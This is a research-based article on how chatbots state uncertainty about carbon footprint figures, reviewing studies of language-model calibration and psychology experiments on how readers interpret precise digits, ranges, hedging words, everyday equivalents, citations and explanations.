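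Models can offer a range unprompted. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it estimated 4.76 million, gave a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million and explained that this was for the metropolitan area. It then offered an estimate for the city alone. A footprint answer could likewise state its system boundary and offer an estimate for a different one.

Coverage was much lower in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked eleven models for 95% ranges around 400 population statistics, including rates of obesity and diabetes, salaries and personality traits. Coverage was between 9% and 44%. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges covered about 43% of answers, compared with 65 to 73% in one of the *QuantSightBench* experiments, which asked for only 90% ranges.

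The prompts' wording may explain part of this gap. At least some asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a survey statistic, and survey researchers use that phrase for the error from interviewing only a sample. A model could have given the small margin of a large survey without including its own uncertainty about the result. Hobor and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, users face the same ambiguity with footprints, because "±5%" might describe the error in the electricity meter reading, the error in the emission factor or the model's uncertainty about either figure.

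For one American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%, so they tended to make common conditions look rare. The conformal correction restored coverage close to 95% in most cases by widening the ranges, but it didn't change the low estimates.

More reasoning gave no consistent improvement. The models produced wider ranges when they reasoned for longer, but coverage did not rise significantly. In a small follow-up, web search made results worse overall, and Gemini 3 Pro's median error rose by 77%. The researchers had calculated the statistics from raw data and chosen ones that no source states directly, so a search could find only similar figures. Footprint questions often have the same problem, since a search may find a figure for cheese in general when the user is asking about a particular cheese.

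### What "90% sure" measures

Models can also state their confidence in a single answer as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared these percentages with accuracy for eleven models and found that confidence averaged 88% while accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

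The researchers asked language models when a person of a given sex who has reached a given age will die, and how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess. For a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. For 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the margin, but by much less than the true probability did.

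Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did far better on this task. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%. The figures for ordinary chat models were 66.5% and 52.8%. The five reasoning models were all from 2025, so this improvement is not new. But life tables are public, and a model may have learned both the ages and their spread from them. A question about an obscure product's footprint is probably more like the one-year questions, where a model has little to learn from and its confidence falls too slowly.

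A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models identical answers to multiple-choice questions, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's. On average, the models' confidence in answers from their own turn was 18 percentage points higher when they stated a percentage and 27 points higher when they used a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied a lot, and for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the percentages differed by only 1.5 points.

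The researchers trace most of the general miscalibration to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It made the models more accurate but less well calibrated, and the chat format added a little more error. Their remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask how likely it is to be correct. Anyone can try something similar by pasting a footprint figure into a new conversation and asking the same question. The study didn't include the big commercial chatbots, so we don't know whether the remedy works on them.

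The confidence percentage a model states may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

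Kumaran measured this as the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. A coin flip would score 0.5. For the four models without reasoning, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68, whereas confidence calculated from token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80. In four reasoning models, too, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness. So when a chatbot says it is 90% sure of a footprint, that may mostly indicate that it would give the same answer again, which is of limited use to someone who wants to know whether the figure is right.

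Models answering health questions may also lack the information they need. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was well calibrated, with 81% confidence and 83% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose the new option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. But GPT-5's confidence fell to 69%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86%.

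This test is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. The description of the patient hadn't changed, so the information was often sufficient and the right answer was missing from the list. A model that ruled out the "insufficient information" option for that reason would have counted as hallucinating. "None of these" would have been a fairer choice. The researchers' other experiment, which is easier to interpret, added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed, with GPT-5's going from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning. But its accuracy hadn't fallen either, and a bare warning gives little reason for lower confidence when the model can still answer the question.

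### Where current models stand

Calibration has improved over several generations of models, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. It fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6, but a human tester still had the smallest error. Recent models can still be poorly calibrated. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344, the highest of these, which matters for anyone whose footprint answer comes from a cheaper model.

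Models of similar age can also differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence while getting about 82% of answers right. The model gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%, which hardly helped users choose which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when other material buried it.

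On very hard problems the gap is still very large. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. It predicted that it would settle 62% of them and settled 10%. Settling ten open conjectures is a remarkable result, but a user relying on the forecast would have been badly misled. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because it favours problems where those estimates are too high.

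| Test | Model | Stated certainty | Right, or inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | small older models, rough estimates | 99% | about 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues | eleven models, population statistics | 95% | 9 to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecasts | 90% | 79% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | GPT-5, medical exam questions | 81% | 83% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol, questions with evidence supplied | about 98% | about 82% |
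| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The tests used different questions, so the table can't rank the models or show a trend. GPT-5 looks better than its successor partly because exam questions suit it. Question difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the model's age, so one calibration figure may not describe how a chatbot handles questions about the footprints of both a banana and a circuit board. None of these tests includes ChatGPT's current GPT-6 models.

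No published test seems to have measured how often a chatbot's range for a footprint contains the reference value. The 175 products in *PCFBench* would be enough for a first attempt. If a perfectly calibrated model gave a 90% range for each product, chance would move the measured coverage only about four or five percentage points above or below 90%, so a shortfall like the one in *QuantSightBench* would be easy to see.

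## Experiments on readers: exact digits, ranges, hedging words and everyday comparisons

A chatbot's ranges would help only people who read them as intended, even if they contained the true footprint as often as promised. Psychologists were testing how people read numbers long before chatbots existed, mostly with repair times, prices, cancer risks and unemployment figures. Applying their results to the footprint of a plate of pasta assumes that people read footprints in much the same way.

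### Exact digits as a sign of knowledge

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by saying what is true and relevant, and by giving as much detail as the listener needs but no more. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, applied this idea to numbers. Someone who knows only roughly how long a project will take says "a year". If they say "52 weeks", listeners assume there is a reason for the smaller unit and take the estimate to be more exact.

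Zhang and Schwarz told 90 students that a construction project would take 1 year, 12 months or 52 weeks, and had them circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

The unit also affected choices. Another 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike through difficult terrain. When the descriptions gave battery life in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, which lasted "up to 120 minutes". When the descriptions gave it in hours, 26% chose that device, now listed as "up to 2 hours", and the rest preferred to pay more for three hours.

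If Grice's account is right, the effect should disappear when the speaker is unlikely to know the answer or can't be trusted. In one experiment, a power company promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours". When participants had read that the company was on a list of the most trustworthy firms, they put the chance of power returning early at 43% after "4 days" and 17% after "96 hours". When they had read that it falsified its financial reports, the unit made no clear difference. Only 65 people took part, so the percentages are rough.

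Extra digits can also make a speaker seem more confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, published in 2014. In the first, volunteers rated other people as more confident in their answers to geography questions when the answers had more digits (20.85 miles instead of 21). In the second, volunteers guessed prices using suggestions from an audience, and they preferred advisers who gave figures like $63 to those who gave figures like $60.

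Treating a more precise number as better informed is sensible when the estimate comes from a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they contained more significant figures, and that the number of digits gave information about accuracy beyond people's stated confidence. But the decimals in a footprint figure often come from multiplication, so they don't show how well informed the figure is.

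People may prefer a precise estimate even when they know it is wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) recounts one of their earlier experiments, which gave people two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", along with the correct answer, 159. Ninety percent judged "140–150" the better estimate, although only the wider range contained the answer.

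Yaniv and Foster measure the accuracy of a range by comparing its error with its width:

normalised error = (true value − midpoint) ÷ width

For "140–150" this gives (159 − 145) ÷ 10, or 1.4. For "50–300" it gives (159 − 175) ÷ 250, or about −0.06, which is much closer to zero. The wide range is therefore more accurate by this measure, but it gives so little information that people still prefer the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster add that speakers get credit for being informative immediately, whereas any penalty for being wrong comes later, when the truth is known. With a footprint the penalty may never come, because nobody finds out the actual emissions from a dinner.

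People are also poor at producing ranges. When Yaniv and Foster had 43 students give 95% ranges for general-knowledge questions, the ranges contained the right answer 43% of the time. The median student's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. But the students' ranges indicated the rough size of their errors, and people may be used to reading ranges that way. If so, they could take a chatbot's 95% range as a rough estimate, like a friend's "four or five hours".

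### A risk calculator that points the other way

Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, found that extra digits made a number slightly less believable. On a mock website, 3,422 American adults answered questions and received an invented lifetime risk of kidney cancer of around 2%, shown with zero to three decimals. The figure rose as decimals were added for half the participants (2, 2.1, 2.13, 2.133) and fell for the other half (2, 1.9, 1.87, 1.867), so the researchers could separate the effect of the decimals from that of a higher or lower risk.

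| Decimals shown | Rated highly believable | Recalled exactly | Recalled to within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 42% | 43% | 94% |

The share of people who found the risk highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points higher with whole numbers than with decimals. The average ratings were much closer, at 4.35 out of 6 for whole numbers and 4.19 for three decimals, a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations. The number of decimals explained only 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

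The recall test came last, after an unrelated survey of about ten minutes. Decimals sharply reduced exact recall, but that comparison is unfair because "2.133" has four digits to remember and "2" has one. When any answer within 50% of the original counted as correct, decimals lowered recall by only one or two percentage points. Participants also tended to perceive risks given with decimals as slightly larger.

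Before the survey and the recall test, the participants had also received a second estimate with a different number of decimals and compared the two. Most saw no difference, and 80% found both equally believable. Slightly more people found the number with fewer decimals more believable (11% against 9%), but more people thought the number with extra decimals was more accurate (17% against 13%) and more scientific (20% against 11%).

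### Why the results disagree

One possible reason is that Witteman and colleagues' numbers came from a machine. In *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), 112 people guessed what retailers pay for a DVD drive. When a retailer gave its selling price as $30, people guessed that its cost was $8.20 lower. When the price was $29.75, they guessed only $4.70 lower, as if the exact price were a better guide to the cost. Other participants were told that a computer program had calculated the price as an average from three shops, and they guessed about $8 lower with either price. Zhang and Schwarz attribute this difference to people expecting a person, but not a program, to choose digits for a reason.

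The evidence for this explanation is thin. Each group had about 28 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Statistically significant results from groups this small tend to exaggerate the true effect. The computer's figure was also an average, and people expect averages to have odd cents. If the explanation were right, a machine's decimals should make no difference, but in the kidney cancer experiment they slightly reduced belief.

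Another possibility is that extra digits persuade people only when the source could plausibly know them. A shop's price to the cent meets that condition, but a person's lifetime risk of kidney cancer to a thousandth of a percentage point does not. According to *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, people may take precision as a sign of expertise unless they think it is unwarranted. If so, the experiments' results are consistent. But a reader who doesn't know how analysts calculate footprints may have no reason to doubt the second decimal.

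The results may also depend on whether people see one number or two. PsyPost's *Do consumers evaluate cell phones differently* reports that people in experiments rated a product with a 731-day warranty lower than one with a 2-year warranty, but mainly when they saw a product on its own. Similarly, someone who gets a single footprint figure from a chatbot might find its decimals slightly odd, while someone comparing two chatbots' answers might pick the one with more decimals because it looks more scientific.

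Plausibility seems the best of these explanations, though no experiment appears to have varied the source, the plausibility and the digits together. Whichever explanation is right, a chatbot should round footprint figures, because decimals either persuade people of an exactness that the data can't support or only make the number harder to remember.

### Ranges and trust

People who publish statistics often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

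In the first experiment, participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the number and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale with the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

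Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding the sentence lowered it by 0.55. If trust follows a bell curve, the average person who saw a range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw the number alone, and the average person who saw the sentence trusted it about as much as someone at the 29th. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range and fell slightly with the sentence. On the BBC website, readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the unemployment rate less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it just as much.

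A small loss of trust isn't necessarily bad, since an uncertain number deserves less trust than a certain one. The sentence may have lowered trust more than the range did because it set no limits on the error, so people could imagine one much larger than the range's 5% either way.

The experiments on range width are more worrying. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure and found no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. Trust was slightly higher when the uncertainty was smaller, whether it was expressed as a range or in words. But with the same data, halving a 95% range leaves one that contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time. A chatbot that gives ranges that are too narrow may therefore gain a little trust.

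All three ranges were narrow compared with those for footprints, extending at most about 10% either side of the estimate. In the third experiment, though, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, yet trust was only 0.10 points lower than with the number alone, a difference that could easily be chance. A sixfold range like the one for the Carbon Footprint Wizard's pizza might not reduce trust much either, but people might also ignore how wide it is.

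In that experiment, trust fell by about half a point when people saw the range without the 116,000, or when they saw "116,000 (±99,000)". The ± format did no significant harm in the next experiment, so the evidence against it is mixed. The safest format seems to be a best estimate followed by both limits of the range.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. These effects were fairly similar across countries, although the range seemed to lower trust more in South Korea.

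In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Although the upper limit was almost three times the lower one, seeing the range did not make people think the forecast was more uncertain, nor did it reduce their trust.

Neither study found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. In that experiment the range replaced the estimate, which may be why it did more harm to trust.

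### "About", "estimated" and "very likely"

Hedging words are the easiest caveat to add to a footprint figure, but readers may not notice them. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" considered the number no less certain than those who read "116,000". Adding "around" to a migration figure had no detectable effect on how certain it seemed either. Someone who reads "about 3 kg, probably between 1.5 and 6" may therefore learn about the uncertainty almost entirely from the range.

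*Context, precision, and social perception* compared "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" and "about fifty minutes" and found that the choice between exact and approximate wording affected how people judged the speaker's status and friendliness. "About" may therefore change someone's impression of the speaker without making the number seem less certain.

Readers can misread stronger words. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but the typical reader takes it to mean roughly 65 to 75%, according to a review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Interpretations also vary a lot, partly with readers' existing beliefs about climate change. Printing the percentage next to the words brings readers closer to the intended meaning.

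Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Making sense of uncertainty*, found that labels such as "high uncertainty" drew attention to uncertainty that people might miss in a more complex numerical display. However, some participants gave the labels so much weight that their choices no longer matched their own values. A shopper who cares mainly about emissions might, for instance, reject the product with the lower footprint because it is labelled "high uncertainty". Participants in the study answered questions about specific outcomes better when they had numerical ranges.

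### Honest to some readers, incompetent to others

In *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1995) report three studies, each with 180 to 272 participants, in which residents of Eugene, Oregon, read simulated news stories about environmental health risks. Some of the stories included a range of estimates. Johnson and Slovic concluded that discussing uncertainty may make an agency look honest to some people and incompetent to others. A small average effect can therefore hide opposite reactions. People also seemed to find a risk of one in a million less credible than one in a thousand, so readers may also doubt that a chatbot prompt emits only a fraction of a gram of CO2e.

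*Lay views on uncertainty in environmental health risk assessment* extended this work with 280 Eugene residents, largely college students, who answered questions about ranges for a chemical in drinking water. According to the review by van der Bles and colleagues, a later re-analysis of this line of research found that 25 to 49% of participants, depending on the study, saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Those shares may not apply to chatbots, because participants were judging a government agency that might have had reasons to play down a danger.

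The same review describes mixed reactions to ranges for health risks. In one experiment, people who saw their risk of colon cancer as a range in text worried more than those who saw a single figure. When the range appeared as a bar graph, they worried less. In focus groups about breast cancer screening, less-educated women found a confidence interval confusing and trusted the information less, while better-educated women generally wanted patients to see it.

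Ranges can also protect a source that turns out to be wrong. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found that people looking back on a forecast tended to blame its source less and find it more credible if the source had given a range. Footprint figures are rarely checked against an outcome, but their publishers do revise them. When Berget AI corrected its Texas figure, a published range covering both the old and new numbers might have made the change look less like a mistake.

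### What readers imagine inside a range

A range doesn't show how likely the values within it are. For many quantities, values near the middle are much more likely than those near the ends. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that people differ widely in how likely they imagine the different values to be. People who were better with numbers were more likely to picture something like a bell curve, as were people who were also given a best estimate. Simple graphics made people's interpretations more alike.

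Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested how 200 students thought values were distributed within a range. In one question, a town averages 30 inches of rain a year, with a 95% chance that any year's total is within 12 inches of that average. The students estimated the chance of a total within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average. The answers are about 38%, 68% and 86% under a bell curve. If every value in the range were equally likely, the first two would be about 24% and 48%.

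Students more often imagined too flat or too wide a spread from 95% ranges than from ranges at a moderate confidence level, such as 75%. A 75% range for the same town would reach about 7 inches either side of the average instead of 12. People may therefore picture the likely values better from a narrower range, provided the chatbot states the confidence level.

The more numerate students gave more accurate answers overall but were also more likely to treat all values in a range as equally likely, which seems somewhat at odds with Dieckmann and colleagues' result. Rinne and Mazzocco had told the students to answer within 15 to 20 seconds, so perhaps the more numerate ones did quick mental arithmetic, halving the probability when the range halved.

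In the earlier example of a portion of food, the best estimate was 3 kg CO2e and the 95% range was 1.4 to 6.3 kg. Someone who mistakenly thinks all values in that range are equally likely would put the chance that the portion emits over 5 kg at more than 25%. Under the lognormal distribution used to calculate the range, the chance is about 9%.

Readers may also interpret a range in the way that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values they considered likely within an ambiguous range. For example, a steak lover could settle on the bottom of a range for beef, while a vegetarian settles on the top. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for numeracy and general reasoning ability, so better mathematical skills don't fully prevent it. Making the correct interpretation clear weakened the effect, and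 a chatbot could do that by adding "most likely close to 3 kg".

This seems to conflict with van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration, in which people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted to uncertainty in much the same way. But the experiment measured how much people trusted the number, not which part of the range they believed. Two people can trust "3 kg, between 1.4 and 6.3" equally while one believes the footprint is near the bottom of the range and the other believes it is near the top.

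Numeracy made less difference to how people read decimals than to how they read ranges. Witteman and colleagues found no sign that the effect of decimals on belief depended on how good people thought they were with numbers. Rounding therefore seems to suit both people who feel confident with numbers and those who don't, while some people need more explanation of ranges than others.

### Everyday comparisons

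A reader who understands the range may still not know whether 3 kg CO2e is a lot. Everyday comparisons are supposed to solve this, as when the Wizard equates its pizza to 122 emails. In *Consumers underestimate the emissions associated with food but are aided by labels* (2019), Adrian Camilleri and colleagues found that people underestimated the emissions from food, and that a label expressing those emissions in minutes of light-bulb use led people to choose soups with lower footprints.

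The label also rated each soup on a scale from green to red, so the light-bulb minutes may not explain all of the change in what people chose. Nor does a change in choices show better understanding, since someone can pick vegetable soup over beef soup because its number is smaller, without any sense of how much either emits. That may be enough for choosing a soup in a shop, but not for deciding whether to worry about soup or about flying.

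The choice of unit can also change how large an amount feels. Zhang and Schwarz cite research in which the gap between two dishwasher warranties influenced people more when given as 84 versus 108 months than as 7 versus 9 years. Witteman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a cancer as riskier when it "kills 1286 out of 10,000 people" than when it "kills 24.14 out of 100 people", although the second is almost twice as deadly. People may think worse of the Wizard's pizza if they see the emails instead of the two hours of television. GPTFootprint switches from cups of water to bathtubs as a user's total grows, which could have a similar effect.

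The yardstick is uncertain too, and this usually disappears from the answer. An equivalent is one footprint divided by another:

equivalent = footprint of the product ÷ footprint of one unit of the yardstick

An everyday equivalent is meant to make a footprint clearer, but it is less certain than the original figure because errors in both the footprint and the yardstick carry over into it. The portion's 3 kg is accurate to within a factor of 2.1. If the yardstick is accurate to within a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the equivalent is accurate only to within a factor of about 2.8.

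A light bulb's footprint depends on the bulb and the electricity, so it is less of a fixed standard than it sounds. With the grid figures that Berget AI uses, a 10-watt LED in Texas would take about 147 hours to match the pizza's 0.49 kg CO2e. An old 60-watt bulb would take only about 25 hours. In Sweden, where electricity is much cleaner, the LED could stay on for more than eight months. A label that gives only one of these figures doesn't show which bulb and grid were chosen.

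Light bulbs work better for energy, because the calculation doesn't need an emission factor. A prompt that uses 0.3 Wh would run a 10-watt bulb for just under two minutes in either place. The prompt's energy use is still uncertain, but the comparison adds almost no further uncertainty as long as the answer gives the bulb's wattage.

Figures given in minutes of life have a similar problem. In 2000, Mary Shaw, Richard Mitchell and Danny Dorling calculated in the *BMJ* that each cigarette shortens a male smoker's life by 11 minutes. They divided a 6.5-year difference in life expectancy by about 312,000 cigarettes, an average smoker's lifetime total. They called the calculation crude, partly because it assumes the harm is spread evenly over a lifetime of smoking. In 2024, Sarah Jackson, Martin Jarvis and Robert West at University College London put the average loss per cigarette at 20 minutes,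 with 17 for men and 22 for women.

Suppose a chatbot converted Leite and colleagues' figure for stuffed cookies, −39.69 minutes, into cigarettes. The same portion would be as bad as 3.6 cigarettes at the old rate and 2 at the new one. Either answer would also suggest that the two harms are equally well established, when the evidence on smoking is far stronger.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for criticising weak medical evidence, made a broader objection to such food figures in 2018. He pointed out that, taken literally, published nutrition studies would imply that eating 12 hazelnuts a day adds 12 years to a person's life, which he considered implausible. People who eat nuts may differ from others in income, exercise and the rest of their diet, and it is hard to adjust the results for all those differences. Estimates of minutes of life per portion depend on the same sort of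 evidence, and converting the results into minutes makes the weaknesses of that evidence harder to see.

One could reasonably defend the minutes as only a way to rank foods, since fish is probably better for most people than stuffed cookies even if both figures are far off. But figures in minutes also encourage readers to add and subtract them. From Leite and colleagues' figures, a reader might conclude that two or three portions of freshwater fish cancel out the cookies, which would require both figures to be accurate as amounts and to apply to that reader.

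## Experiments with chatbot answers: sources, explanations, warnings and confidence statements

Chatbots usually present a footprint figure with other material, such as links, an ingredient-by-ingredient breakdown, a warning that AI can make mistakes, or a statement of confidence. Researchers have tested such additions by showing people AI answers with and without them. Most of these experiments used questions with a right answer, such as trivia or exam problems. Some measured stated trust by asking people for a rating, while others measured reliance by recording whether people followed the answer.

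### Sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a number in square brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, while others got addresses that the software had picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

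Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain is under a fifth of a standard deviation. The evidence for the gain is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical tests treat ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but they report no direct test of this. In their regression, citations add 0.39 points and randomness subtracts 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. The penalty for randomness is hard to explain, because participants looked at an address for only about 10% of the answers that had one and couldn't otherwise tell a random citation from a relevant one. Answers whose random citations they did check had an average rating of 7.55, which isn't low enough to explain a penalty of 0.27 across all answers. Trust also didn't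 fall significantly in the questions after a check. Much of the penalty may therefore be a chance difference between the groups. If so, an unchecked citation adds the same small amount of trust whether it is random or relevant.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less. But they chose to check, so distrust may have led them to do it. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the experiment didn't measure reliance.

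Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how sources and explanations affect people's reliance on an AI's answers. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with three clickable sources, with a one-paragraph explanation, or with both. The researchers recorded how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

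| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The top row looks odd because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10. But chatbots usually explain their answers too, and when people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw an answer with neither.

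Sources also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong, people's average confidence in their final answer was 4.92 out of 7 if they saw only Theta's answer and 5.43 if they also saw sources, even though two-thirds of those who saw sources still gave the wrong answer.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful, and even they were wrong more often than right. The test also favored sources, because they were all real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look better supported without giving anyone a way to correct it.

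If people rarely open links, one remedy is to show them the evidence directly. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches them to evidence in research papers, and marks the claims that have no support. They tested it on 26 NASA researchers, who are not lay readers. Each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations.

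Trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, a drop of 0.44 standard deviations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The result was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. So the researchers trusted the AI less but didn't edit its text more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people kept the AI's wording to avoid a mentally tiring job. That is plausible, especially as the participants were unpaid volunteers, but a study of 26 people could also have missed a moderate change. The measure is also crude for numbers, because someone who corrects "1.37 kg" to "5 kg" has fixed the most important error in a sentence while leaving nearly all its words unchanged.

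### Explanations

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. It also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about 70% to 28%, whether or not the answer was right. With a footprint figure, a follow-up question may be the only way to find out which country or portion size it is based on.

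An explanation that increases overreliance can still be worth having if the AI is usually right. If it is right with probability p, the share of people who end up with the right answer is:

p × (agreement when right) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement when wrong)

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the figures in the table give 69% with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. Adding the explanation helps once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, assuming that people would react to a better AI as they did to Theta. Much of the case against explanations therefore depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

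Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could have alerted readers to the error. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People still accepted 70% of the self-contradicting answers, compared with 83% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions arose naturally in three particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. The Carbon Footprint Wizard's pizza answer also contradicted itself, since the figures for its ingredients didn't add up to its total, but readers would have to add them up to notice.

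Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different kinds of explanation. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different format: the answer only, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation of why the answer was supposedly right, or arguments for and against it.

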